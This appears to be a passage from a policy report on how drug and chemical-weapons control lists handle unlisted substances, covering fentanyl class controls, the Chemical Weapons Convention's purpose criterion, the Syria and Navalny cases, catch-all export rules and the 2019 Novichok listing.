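Class entries would face a more serious problem if producers moved to another group of drugs, because a family covers only substances built on the same core. The Congressional Research Service reports criticism that the fentanyl class misses dangerous opioids chemically unrelated to fentanyl. Nitazenes are one such group. Green (2026), in *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses*, describes two more recent arrivals, a class of opioids called orphines and a powerful tranquilliser called medetomidine. Green cites David Zhu, a drug supply researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, whose papers link the listing of one substance to the spread of newer ones.

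The sequence of events fits that explanation, and China's experience with nitazenes is a clear case of substitution within a group. It is harder to show that class control of fentanyls caused the move to other groups. Traffickers also adopt new drugs because they are cheaper, stronger or easier to smuggle, and might have moved to these groups anyway. To test the claim, researchers would need a comparison, such as one between similar markets that adopted class controls at different times. Substitution is a likely drawback of class control, but its size is unknown.

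### Harmless and useful members

Researchers' main objection to class entries is that they ban substances nobody has examined. Representatives of eight research organisations raised such concerns with the GAO. Most thought the fentanyl class might include useful medicines or substances with little potential for abuse, and that Schedule I status would discourage scientists from looking for them. One of their examples was remifentanil, a surgical painkiller that would have fallen into the Schedule I class if it did not already have its own entry in Schedule II. Another was naloxone, which is not in the fentanyl class. It resembles the opioid oxycodone in structure but has the opposite effect, and it reverses opioid overdoses.

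No one knows how many such substances the class contains. By March 2021 HHS had assessed 15 members individually and found that all 15 were active opioids with high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The 15 were not a random sample, which limits how far this result supports controlling the whole class. The DEA had picked them from substances found in forensic laboratories, and traffickers have no reason to sell an inactive drug. Of 31 fentanyl analogues that have their own entries and would otherwise fit the class definition, five (16 per cent) are in Schedule II because they have medical uses. That sample is also skewed, since companies had developed some of those drugs as medicines.

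The DEA has misjudged substances by their structure before. In 1985 it temporarily listed two fentanyl analogues because they resembled controlled drugs, then removed them a year later after finding no evidence that people would abuse them. The agency regards the removal as proof that the system corrects its mistakes. In 2020 it controlled one of them again, this time as a precursor of fentanyl, so a substance may be worth controlling even if it is useless as a drug.

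The objection also applies to criminal cases. Under the Analogue Act, prosecutors have to prove that a substance acts like a controlled drug or that the seller meant it to. A class entry based on structure removes that requirement, so a court could convict someone over a substance with no harmful effect. All five criminal justice and civil rights organisations that the GAO interviewed raised this concern, and all five worried about mandatory minimum sentences for trace amounts. Congress still applied mandatory minimums to the class in the HALT Fentanyl Act.

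Schedule I status slows research. The DEA had approved all 28 scientists who applied to study substances in the class between 2018 and the GAO's report, and federal review of a complete new application took a median of about two months. State and university approvals add to that time, and officials at the National Institutes of Health and some research organisations said the whole process could take more than a year. These figures leave out scientists who never applied.

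Congress responded with easier access for research on all Schedule I drugs:

- Scientists with funding from HHS or the Department of Veterans Affairs, or with federal permission to test a new drug, can notify the DEA instead of going through full registration. Those already registered for Schedule I or II research can start within 30 days, and the DEA must act on other complete requests within 45.
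- Scientists registered for Schedule I research who are already studying a substance when it enters the schedule can continue, provided they apply within 90 days.
- One registration can cover several sites belonging to the same institution in a city or county, and researchers can make small quantities for their own studies.

These provisions make it easier to study a banned substance but not to remove it from control. In 2019, a working group of federal agencies recommended that Congress combine class control with a faster removal process, so that officials could remove a harmless member on less evidence than usual. Several bills included such a process, but the HALT Fentanyl Act does not. A harmless member therefore stays in Schedule I until Congress acts or HHS completes a full assessment, which may be the first anyone has made of that substance. The government has to gather evidence before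 it controls a substance by name, but under the class entry someone has to gather evidence to lift control, and a company may see little profit in doing so for an untested compound.

Entries that name a single compound can obstruct research too. The advocacy group Students for Sensible Drug Policy makes that complaint about SR-17018 in *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026). SR-17018 came from publicly funded research into safer treatments for pain and opioid dependence. People already knew about it and could argue for it, but a class entry also covers compounds that nobody defends because nobody has made them.

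### Recognising a listed item

Broad entries are harder for non-chemists to apply. A customs officer usually has only the chemical name or registry number on a declaration form to go on, with many more forms waiting and an exporter who loses money if the shipment is held up. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) explains why looking the chemical up on a list often fails. One chemical can have a dozen names, its salts and other variants have their own registry numbers, which may not be listed, and the officer may have to check several overlapping lists.

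Family entries make this worse because they don't name their members. The first three entries in the CWC's Schedule 1 are families. Even a trained chemist needs time to work out whether a given chemical belongs to one, and an officer without that training will find it extremely difficult. The OPCW's searchable database contains only known members of each family, so a newly made member would not be in it. Partly for practical reasons like these, the Australia Group names each chemical on its precursor list individually, although this leaves gaps that a family entry would close.

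The Stimson Center and chemists at American University developed software to do the comparison. It converts a name or registry number into a molecular structure and checks that structure against the description of each family, so it can recognise a member that nobody has made before. The prototype covered eight control lists. According to the Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement*, the team tried it on randomly selected, anonymised customs declarations. Canada's defence research agency tested it in 2022.

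Those tests showed that the method could work but that officers could not yet use the prototype themselves. It could not pick out the chemical's name from the rest of a declaration, it handled only one query at a time, and users often had to look a chemical up elsewhere before the software could recognise it. American University has since released a free web version, built by the chemist Stefano Costanzi, which covers the CWC schedules, the Australia Group's precursors and the chemical entries on Wassenaar's munitions list. The release announcement gives no error rates. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has argued that such software would help officials and companies handle families, which would remove one reason for listing chemicals individually.

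The software can check only what the exporter has declared, so a false name will produce a wrong result. It also works only for entries that define membership by structure alone. A program can establish that a molecule has the right core and the permitted attachments, but it can't settle whether two molecules are "substantially similar" when expert witnesses disagree. For a ban based on a substance's effects, it could at best predict what a laboratory would find.

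## How purpose-based clauses reach items on no list

Britain's law on psychoactive substances covers anything with a psychoactive effect, so Parliament had to exempt coffee, beer and other products by name. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines what it covers by an effect, toxicity, but it exempts purposes instead of products. The same chemical can therefore be lawful or a weapon depending on what its holder intends to do with it, even if no official has listed it.

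### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The definition applies to all such chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Each of them is a chemical weapon, and so is each precursor, unless it meets two conditions. The holder must intend it for a purpose that the convention permits, and its type and quantity must be consistent with that purpose. Article II permits four kinds of purpose:

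- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on the chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control at home

Inspectors can't observe intent, but they can measure how much of a chemical is present and judge whether that amount fits the stated purpose. Suppose a laboratory says that it keeps a lethal compound to calibrate its instruments. A few milligrams would fit that explanation, but 50 kilograms would not. The quantity condition helps much less if the suspected purpose is to kill one person, because the amount involved may be no larger than a research sample.

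The chemical weapons convention allows police to use the tear gas CS against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has made three technical visits to Ukraine at that country's request and confirmed CS in samples from the battlefield, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Laboratory tests can identify CS, but whether its use was illegal depends on the circumstances of its release. The samples also can't establish who released it, and allegations against both sides in the war continue to grow.

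The convention binds states, so it requires each member to apply the same prohibitions to people on its territory through criminal law. A definition this broad can catch conduct that has little to do with arms control. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman who spread toxic chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, causing a minor burn to the rival's thumb. They used the American law that implements the convention and closely follows its Article II definition. The US Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to reach a local assault of this kind, although its words, read literally, seemed to cover it.

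### A ban wider than the inspections

The prohibition covers every toxic chemical, but routine declaration and inspection mostly follow the schedules. A country can therefore declare everything the schedules require and still break the convention with a chemical it never had to report.

Inspection figures are a misleading measure of how well the system covers unlisted chemicals. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 70 at facilities that handle scheduled chemicals and 130 at plants in the residual class for unlisted organic chemicals. But inspectors visit the residual-class plants mainly to look for Schedule 1 production, and small producers of unlisted chemicals have nothing to declare. Chlorine falls outside even the residual class, which covers only carbon compounds.

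The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) points out that the schedules also omit many toxins (poisons that living things produce), which puts them beyond routine declaration and inspection, especially where states don't produce them in large quantities. The general purpose criterion usually becomes relevant to such chemicals only after an attack, or after an intelligence service or a defector has revealed a programme.

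### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile of chemical weapons, which other states helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that all the declared chemicals shipped out of the country had been destroyed by January 2016. The destruction did not include Syria's industrial chlorine, since waterworks and factories need it.

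On 1 October 2016 a helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder on a cave system near Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people and affecting dozens more. An OPCW fact-finding mission concluded in 2022 that someone had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon there. In January 2026 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, whose job is to name perpetrators, attributed the attack to a helicopter under the control of the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds" to believe, the same standard it had applied in 2023 when it found that chlorine dropped by the Syrian air force killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. The Assad government always denied using chemical weapons.

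The general purpose criterion was easy to apply to these attacks, because chlorine is toxic and dropping a cylinder of it from a helicopter has no peaceful purpose. States didn't have to add chlorine to a schedule, which would have burdened a huge lawful industry. Proving who was responsible took far longer. The Kafr Zeita investigation began more than seven years after the attack and lasted from March 2024 to December 2025. It was helped by the fall of the Assad government in December 2024, after which the new authorities gave investigators access to Syrian territory and original documents.

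The criterion also complicates the search for what remains of Syria's programme, because an ordinary-looking object may or may not be a weapon. Experts from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked Syria to leave them in place because they might count as chemical weapons. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them, and the government opened an investigation. At the scrapyard, the OPCW team saw parts that may have come from the cylinders. A trace of a Schedule 1 chemical in a sample may be enough to raise a serious question, but to assess a cylinder with civilian uses, investigators also need evidence that a scrapyard can largely destroy, including its markings and modifications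 and the records of the unit that held it.

### The epibatidine dispute

In Syria the main disagreement was about facts. In 2026 Russia disputed both the facts and whether the convention applied.

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Russian authorities said that he fell ill after a walk and died of natural causes. On 14 February 2026, the foreign ministries of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that European laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from the skin of South American frogs, in samples from his body. Epibatidine is on none of the convention's schedules. The ministries said that Russia had the "means, motive and opportunity" to administer it (Lawless, 2026, *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*) and that poisoning was "highly likely" to be the cause of death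 (Kyiv Post, *‘Absurd Insinuations’*). The same day, the five governments reported Russia to the OPCW's Director-General for breaking the convention.

Russia sent the OPCW a formal note dated 16 February, and its representative there, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected the accusation as absurd. Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) also reports his argument that the OPCW could not take up the matter, because a different treaty, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC), deals with toxins of this kind.

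The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives this argument little support. Article II applies to toxic chemicals of any origin, whether a frog or a laboratory produced them. Schedule 1 lists two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, which would make no sense if only the other treaty covered toxins. In a letter to the five governments on 2 March, the Director-General said that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, and that the convention's coverage of epibatidine does not prevent states from also dealing with it under the BTWC. He repeated this on 10 March to the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing body. The Lieber Institute's analysis also concludes that both treaties apply. Even the accusers used different terms; the French foreign minister wrote of "biological weapons" and Navalny's widow of a "chemical weapon".

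The choice of treaty matters because only one has inspectors. The BTWC prohibits toxins without a peaceful justification, but it has no body that verifies compliance. Its members can consult one another voluntarily or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The OPCW can investigate, including through a challenge inspection, which one member can demand of another at short notice. On the Executive Council's recommendation, the conference of all member states can also restrict a violator's rights, as it did with Syria in 2021. Russia has no veto in either body, and in March 2026 it attended the Council as an observer, without a vote. If the other members had accepted Russia's reading, the complaint would have moved to a forum where Russia could block it.

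On 5 March the five governments used Article IX of the convention to ask the Executive Council to obtain clarification from Russia about possible non-compliance. The Council's chairperson forwarded the request the same day, and Article IX gave Russia ten days to answer. The Council discussed the matter at its 10 to 13 March session and, according to the OPCW, "decided to remain seized" of it, which kept the question open without a finding against Russia.

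At that session, Britain's ambassador, Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, thanked the Director-General for confirming that the convention covers epibatidine and called on Russia to answer the questions in full. Cyprus's ambassador, Attas (2026), speaking for the European Union in *Statement of the European Union*, took note "with concern" of the five governments' conclusion. On 12 March Tarabrin called the joint statement unfounded and "purely provocative", according to TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*. He accused Western governments of relying on supposedly classified information and of trying to distract attention from their own plans. In TASS's account, he did not return to the argument about scope.

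Russia replied formally on 13 March, within the ten days, as the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) shows. France wrote to the Council again on 4 May about both the request and the reply, and the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) placed that letter among the documents for the July session. The letter suggests that the reply had not satisfied the governments that asked. During an earlier exchange of questions, about the 2020 poisoning of Navalny, The Moscow Times (2021) described the further steps that Article IX allows. The accusers can request further clarification and then a group of experts. If the issue remains unresolved after 60 days, they can call special sessions of the Council and, if necessary, of the whole membership.

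By early May this procedure had produced questions, an answer and a follow-up letter, but no OPCW finding on how Navalny died. Other consequences have been political. Britain imposed sanctions on Russian developers of chemical poisons, according to Radio Svoboda's *Британія запровадила санкції проти російських розробників хімічних отрут*. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). The three earlier defeats came before the epibatidine accusation, so the vote is weak evidence of how many states believe it.

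The general purpose criterion gave the five governments a strong argument that epibatidine was covered, even though no one had listed it. The Director-General's reading is persuasive, but the Council did not vote on it and Russia has not publicly accepted it. The criterion also did not help establish the facts. If somebody gave Navalny a lethal toxin in prison, the purpose is hardly in doubt, but whether that happened and on whose orders remain open questions. The five governments rely on analyses from their own national investigations and on an inference from Russia's control of the prison. When the Director-General confirmed the legal position, he spoke of the toxin "reportedly identified" and did not endorse the finding.

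The OPCW also has no standing power to identify the culprit. Member states gave the team that attributed the Kafr Zeita attack its mandate in 2018, and that mandate covers only Syria. The Director-General told the Council that a similar arrangement for any other country would need a separate decision by the OPCW's governing bodies. A challenge inspection is legally possible, but the Lieber Institute notes that states have hesitated to request one even after alleged attacks. Inspectors might also find little at the prison two years after a death.

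Intent would have been much harder to prove before the alleged poisoning. According to the Director-General, laboratories have studied epibatidine since the 1990s in search of new painkillers, although researchers abandoned it because it was too toxic. A state holding a small amount could have cited that research as its reason. The criterion would still have made the stock illegal if officials meant to kill with it, but an inspector would have had almost no way of knowing what they intended.

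### Chemicals that nobody has made yet

Artificial intelligence may increase the number of toxic chemicals that the ban covers but the schedules don't list. In December 2024 the OPCW's Director-General set up a working group on AI under the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board. By March 2026 the group's report was on the OPCW's website, though the board still had to formally adopt it and the Director-General still had to endorse it. According to the OPCW, the report's subjects include automated and remotely operated laboratories, the creation and reliability of data, AI governance, the prediction of molecular properties, and simulation and training.

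Of these subjects, property prediction is the most closely connected to the schedules. A model that predicts toxicity can help a drug company discard dangerous candidates early, but someone could also misuse it to look for harmful compounds that no state has listed. The convention's definition would cover such a compound as soon as it existed, because it doesn't depend on who or what designed the compound. A schedule would cover the compound only if it fitted a family entry. Otherwise a small producer would have nothing to declare. AI therefore puts more strain on verification than on the legal prohibition.

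The same tools could help states decide what to list. The Schedule 1 criterion on structural resemblance already lets them rely on predicted properties, and a model's prediction may be the only evidence available for a new compound. States would then argue about the model's reliability and training data. They would also have to decide how much of the prediction work to publish, since a list of predicted dangers could help an attacker.

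In 2025 the OPCW also began using an AI-supported platform that scans scientific publications, patent applications and news. The organisation presents it mainly as a way to follow technology trends and find equipment to test. It might also give early warning of a worrying new chemical, but only if someone published or patented the work.

### Catch-all export controls

The general purpose criterion depends on a person's own intentions, but an exporter who means no harm may be selling to a buyer who might. Governments therefore use catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. Without them, an exporter could legally sell a weapons programme goods that fall just short of an entry's technical threshold.

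The US catch-all rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters need a licence for any item subject to the regulations, even one in the residual class EAR99, if they know the buyer will use it for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Other rules cover military end uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, and some work on advanced chips and supercomputers. The EU's main catch-all rule is Article 4 of its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. It covers the same weapons, military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods exported without permission. Article 5 adds unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression or serious human rights violations.

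| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the exporter must know | That the prohibited use is certain or highly probable | That the buyer intends the prohibited use |
| What the exporter must then do | Obtain a licence before shipping | Notify the national authority, which decides whether a licence is needed |
| How an authority can intervene | It informs the company that a licence is required | It informs the company that a licence is required |

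The American definition of knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true. Officials can infer this from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them, so a sales team can't protect itself by telling a customer not to mention the end use. Official guidance lists warning signs, such as a buyer whose business has no need for the product or one who refuses routine installation and training. The EU's basic test of being "aware" is narrower, but member states may extend the duty to exporters who have only grounds for suspicion.

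Suppose a company receives an order for unlisted vacuum pumps from a trading firm that shares an address with a missile institute. The firm says the pumps are for a food factory. Under the American test, the company would take a serious risk by shipping the pumps without asking more questions, because officials could later argue that it had reason to know about a missile use. In an EU country that applies only the basic test, the company could argue more plausibly that it was not aware of one. It might still consult the authority, because a prosecutor who later found an incriminating email would interpret "aware" less favorably to the company.

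A notification letter removes this doubt for the company that receives it. If an authority has intelligence that the food factory doesn't exist, it can inform the exporter that the sale needs a licence, whatever the exporter knew. US lawyers call these "is informed" letters. They can cover one transaction or every sale of a product to a country, and they take effect without the months of negotiation that a new list entry requires. Nvidia received one in April 2025 about its H20 chip. Similarly, the European Commission can designate an AI model as posing systemic risk even if its training fell below the compute threshold.

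A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product may go on selling until it gets a letter of its own or the government publishes a general rule. The recipient may already have designed the product, built it and signed contracts, assuming that no licence was needed. In the EU, national authorities apply the rule separately and may judge similar exports differently. The regulation makes this harder for exporters to exploit by requiring an authority to consult any other authority that has refused an essentially identical transaction before approving the new one.

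Exporters without a letter bear most of the uncertainty. They can look up a listed item in minutes, but to apply a catch-all they have to investigate their customers. Suppose a company fills 10,000 orders a year for an unlisted valve, each from a different customer, and five of those customers work for weapons programmes. If its screening flags four of the five and 1 per cent of the others, its staff must examine about 104 orders to find four bad ones. The other 100 customers face delays, and some may turn to a supplier that asks fewer questions. The fifth weapons buyer gets the valves, and the company may have done nothing wrong, because a rule based on knowledge doesn't punish a seller who checked carefully and was deceived.

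A cautious company can cut its legal risk by refusing all orders from a country or industry with a bad reputation. Each refusal is rational for the company, but together they can block more lawful trade than the government intended. Comparing catch-alls with longer lists is difficult because officials can count the licences they refuse, but not the sales that exporters abandoned without applying for a licence or the weapons buyers who deceived exporters.

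## How a treaty list is amended and how long it takes

Purpose clauses and catch-all controls apply to unlisted items, but most routine duties begin only when states add a chemical to one of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. According to *Looking ahead* (2024), an essay on verification under the convention, the schedules also shape the tests that OPCW-designated laboratories must pass and form the core of members' export control lists. All of these checks are weaker for a dangerous chemical until it is listed.

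### The two procedures in Article XV

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow procedure for amending the treaty and a quicker one for changing its annexes. Every change to the Annex on Chemicals, which holds the schedules, goes through the quicker procedure. Purely administrative or technical changes to most other annex provisions can use it too. Changes to the rules on challenge inspections or to the definition of a chemical weapon, which is in the body of the treaty, must go through the slow procedure. States therefore made the list much easier to change than the prohibition behind it.

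A change to the schedules goes through these steps:

1. A member state sends the Director-General a proposed text with supporting information, and the Director-General passes it on to all members.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates its consequences for the convention and for the way states implement it.
3. Within 90 days, the Executive Council recommends that members adopt or reject the proposal, and explains why.
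4. Members have 90 days after receiving the recommendation to object. If nobody objects, the recommendation becomes final without a vote.
5. If any member objects, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, decides at its next session.
6. The Director-General notifies members of an approved change, and it takes effect for all of them 180 days later.

An unopposed proposal therefore takes about 360 days: 90 for the Council's recommendation, 90 for objections and 180 before the change takes effect. The Director-General's 60 days run during the Council's 90, so they add no time. This total assumes that the Council uses all its time, that members receive its recommendation the same day, and that the Director-General announces the approval as soon as the objection period ends. The wording could be read as starting the Council's 90 days only when the evaluation arrives,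 which could bring the total to 420. But in 2019 the Council acted on the 90th day after one proposal and the 88th day after another, so it evidently treats the two periods as overlapping.

The early steps can go faster, since 60 and 90 days are maximums. But even if the Director-General and the Council finished on the day a proposal arrived, members would still have 90 days to object and 180 to prepare. An urgent and uncontroversial listing would take nine months, unless the Council recommended, or the Conference decided on, a shorter final wait.

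A single objection can't defeat a proposal, but it can delay it by months because the Conference normally meets once a year. The Conference has to treat the proposal as a matter of substance. Under the convention, members should seek consensus on such matters, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide.

A single state can block an amendment to the treaty itself. A third of the members (65 of 193) must first support holding an Amendment Conference within 30 days of the text being circulated. At that conference, a majority of all members (97) must vote in favour and none may vote against. The amendment takes effect 30 days after every state that voted in favour has ratified it. Article XV sets no deadline for ratification, so one of those states could delay the amendment indefinitely. Changes to the schedules need no ratification, as the Director-General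 reminded members in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019).

### Nerve agents that governments kept off the list

States have changed the schedules only once since the convention took effect in 1997. They added the Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, and a separate class of nerve agents.

*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty negotiations, because they feared that a listing would expose their intelligence sources and draw other countries' attention to a new class of weapon. The 1993 schedules therefore left these agents out. Accusations about a secret Soviet programme later appeared in the open literature, as Kelle recounts, but no state proposed changing the schedules.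 Russia has consistently denied researching or producing the agents.

On 4 March 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which rejected the accusation. In April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on any schedule. At the end of June, Dawn Sturgess and another person fell ill in nearby Amesbury after she sprayed herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. She died on 8 July.

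More than seven months passed between the Salisbury attack and the first formal proposal. Guatemala raised the possibility of using Article XV on 4 April, and two weeks later Russia suggested that the Director-General prepare a draft change. But only a member state can propose a change, and Kelle thinks the governments calling for OPCW staff to draft one had not fully appreciated this. The Director-General asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board for advice, and in early July the board recommended that members consider whether to change the schedules.

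The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). Russia submitted a rival proposal on 29 November (OPCW, *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019).

### Broad families against narrow entries

Both proposals would have put Novichoks in Schedule 1, the strictest tier. They disagreed about how much else should go in.

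The joint proposal described two broad families of chemicals so that it would cover toxic variants someone might make in future. Kelle gives an estimate of about 300 billion theoretically possible members, but this leaves out some kinds of variation. With those included, there is no upper limit.

Russia's proposal had five elements and was much narrower than the joint proposal where they overlapped. Its first two elements covered just seven chemicals, all already in the joint proposal's families. The third named one more agent. The fourth described two families from an unrelated class of nerve agents, which the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth covered 14 chemicals that some publications had linked to the Novichok programme.

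Critics of the joint proposal, including Russia, said its families might include substances of fairly low toxicity. They also said two families might not be enough, and academic researchers likewise saw gaps in both proposals. Both criticisms can be true, since even a very large family can leave out closely related substances.

Covering too many chemicals probably mattered less here than it did for fentanyl, whose relatives include several medicines. Costanzi and Koblentz mention that the Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichok agents. In August 2019 the US Commerce Department asked companies how the proposed additions would affect their lawful business. If nobody makes or wants the members of a family, a near-ban on them barely affects industry. But the evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because nobody has made or tested most of the 300 billion chemicals.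 A chemist who later found a use for one would have to work within Schedule 1's limits.

Some of the chemicals in both proposals were already covered by a broad Schedule 2 entry, so the change moved them to a stricter tier, Schedule 1. The drafters of the original schedules had provided that a chemical covered by entries in both schedules counts as a Schedule 1 chemical.

### From proposal to entry into force

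The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it. The Council had to consider the five elements of the Russian proposal as a package, and it rejected the proposal on 25 February. OPCW staff had judged that the fifth element did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Council members could not agree on it.

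Both recommendations would have become final if no one had objected. On 9 April, five days before the objection period for the joint proposal ended, Russia objected to its approval. Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian proposal. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference, which was not due to meet until November.

| Step for the joint proposal | Latest day if nobody objects | What happened |
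|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0 | 16 October 2018 (day 0) |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 | 14 December 2018 (day 59) |
| Council's recommendation | 90 | 14 January 2019 (day 90) |
| End of objection period | 180 | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 (day 175) |
| Conference decision | Not needed | 27 November 2019 (day 407) |
| Notification of members | 180 | 10 December 2019 (day 420) |
| Entry into force | 360 | 7 June 2020 (day 600) |

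Without the objection, the joint proposal would have taken effect in October 2019. The objection delayed it by 240 days, nearly all of them spent waiting for the Conference.

Governments used the wait to negotiate. On 30 April Russia offered talks with the three sponsors on merging the texts, but the sponsors insisted that the Conference decide on each separately. In September Russia dropped the fifth element, and on 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* quotes the Director-General as saying that the annex had changed for "the first time in its history".

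Adopting the decisions by consensus was an achievement while members were also in conflict over chemical attacks in Syria. It also meant that Russia, which most members blamed for the Salisbury poisoning, had accepted the new entries. OPCW staff then combined the two decisions into four entries, and most of Russia's narrow items became examples within the broad families.

The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) dates the entry into force to 7 June 2020, exactly 180 days after the Director-General's notification. The UK government's *94nd session of the executive council of the OPCW* gives the same date, but Kelle gives 20 June.

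### After the change took effect

States did not have to declare work with the newly listed chemicals immediately. The convention sets no deadline for declaring a laboratory that is already working with a chemical when states add it to Schedule 1, so OPCW staff had to derive one from the existing rules. A state that planned to continue such work in 2021 had to declare the laboratory by 2 October 2020. Reports on past work were due by 31 March 2021 and had to cover only the period from 7 June 2020 onwards. However, states had to give notice of transfers to other states from the day the entries took effect.

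Because the duties did not apply to the past, a state could avoid declaring a site by closing it before they took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz point to the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced it would demolish the centre. Under the new entries, Russia would not have to declare the centre if it finished the demolition by June 2020. Russia had another explanation for the timing, since it had recently finished destroying its declared stockpile. But the long interval between a proposal and its entry into force gives any state time to dismantle facilities it does not want to declare.

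National law can lag further behind. A change to the schedules binds every member without ratification, but most governments still have to add it to their own rules before companies and individuals must comply. Canada co-sponsored the change, yet it entered into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after the OPCW's date, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendements à la Convention sur l’interdiction de la mise au point* (2021). Thailand's industry ministry opened a public consultation on adding the four entries to its hazardous substances list in May 2026, almost six years after they entered into force internationally, according to ChemRadar's *Thailand Revises Hazardous Substances List, Proposes Adding 4 CWC-Controlled Substances* (2026).

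The procedure took 600 of the 826 days between the Salisbury attack and the entry into force, but a much smaller share of the time since the 1990s, when governments knew about the agents and chose not to list them. A faster Article XV procedure would not have changed that choice. The states that know most about a new weapon may also have the strongest reasons to keep it secret, which would keep it off a public list.

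### The Navalny poisoning of 2020

In August 2020, two to three months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Germany, where he was treated, asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW reported in October that the agent shared structural features with several of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. In a 2026 sanctions document, the Council of the EU described it as a nerve agent from the Novichok group.

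Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated it becomes. The case supports that conclusion, since governments argued for more than a year over the wording of these entries and a closely related agent still fell outside them. The case is much weaker evidence of boundary-gaming, because whoever chose the agent may have had it for years, and no public evidence shows that its absence from the schedules influenced the choice. Listing the agent would have given a poisoner little reason to hesitate, because the convention's rule about purpose already made any such use illegal, and someone who keeps a nerve agent for assassinations is unlikely to declare it.

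*Looking ahead* notes that OPCW-designated laboratories promptly identified Novichoks in both 2018 and 2020, even though those agents were not on the list. Listing mainly helps with lawful activity, by giving companies, customs officers and inspectors something definite to check. It can do much less about a secret state programme.

The diplomatic response focused on the facts of the case. Russia first proposed a visit by OPCW experts. The Director-General said repeatedly that a team was ready, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put four formal questions to Russia under the convention's clarification procedure. Russia replied within days with a long compilation of documents that, in Kelle's view, did not answer the questions, and it accused Western governments of misusing the convention. The next month 55 states repeated the request. The epibatidine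 dispute that followed Navalny's death also concerned a chemical that was not on any schedule.

*Looking ahead* favours a thorough review of the schedules but considers further changes difficult in the present political climate. As an alternative, it proposes that the OPCW and its laboratories give more attention to unlisted chemicals, and that governments add known threats to their own export lists. States can do both without anyone's consent. These measures would improve detection and trade controls, but they would not fill the gap in routine verification because neither creates a duty to declare anything.

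### Majority votes on drugs

No single state can hold up a decision of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, because the Commission votes on each substance by majority. What happens after the vote depends on the treaty, according to UNODC:

| Convention | When a listing takes effect | Time for a state to request a review |
|---|---|---|
| 1961, narcotic drugs | When each state receives notice of it | 90 days |
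| 1971, psychotropic substances | 180 days after the notice | 180 days |
| 1988, precursors | 180 days after the notice | 180 days |

The UN's Economic and Social Council carries out the review and can confirm, alter or reverse the listing. A request for review sends the case to another body, as an objection does under the CWC, but a state makes the request after the Commission has decided. Under the 1961 convention, a state may have to control a drug while it is still considering whether to ask for a review.

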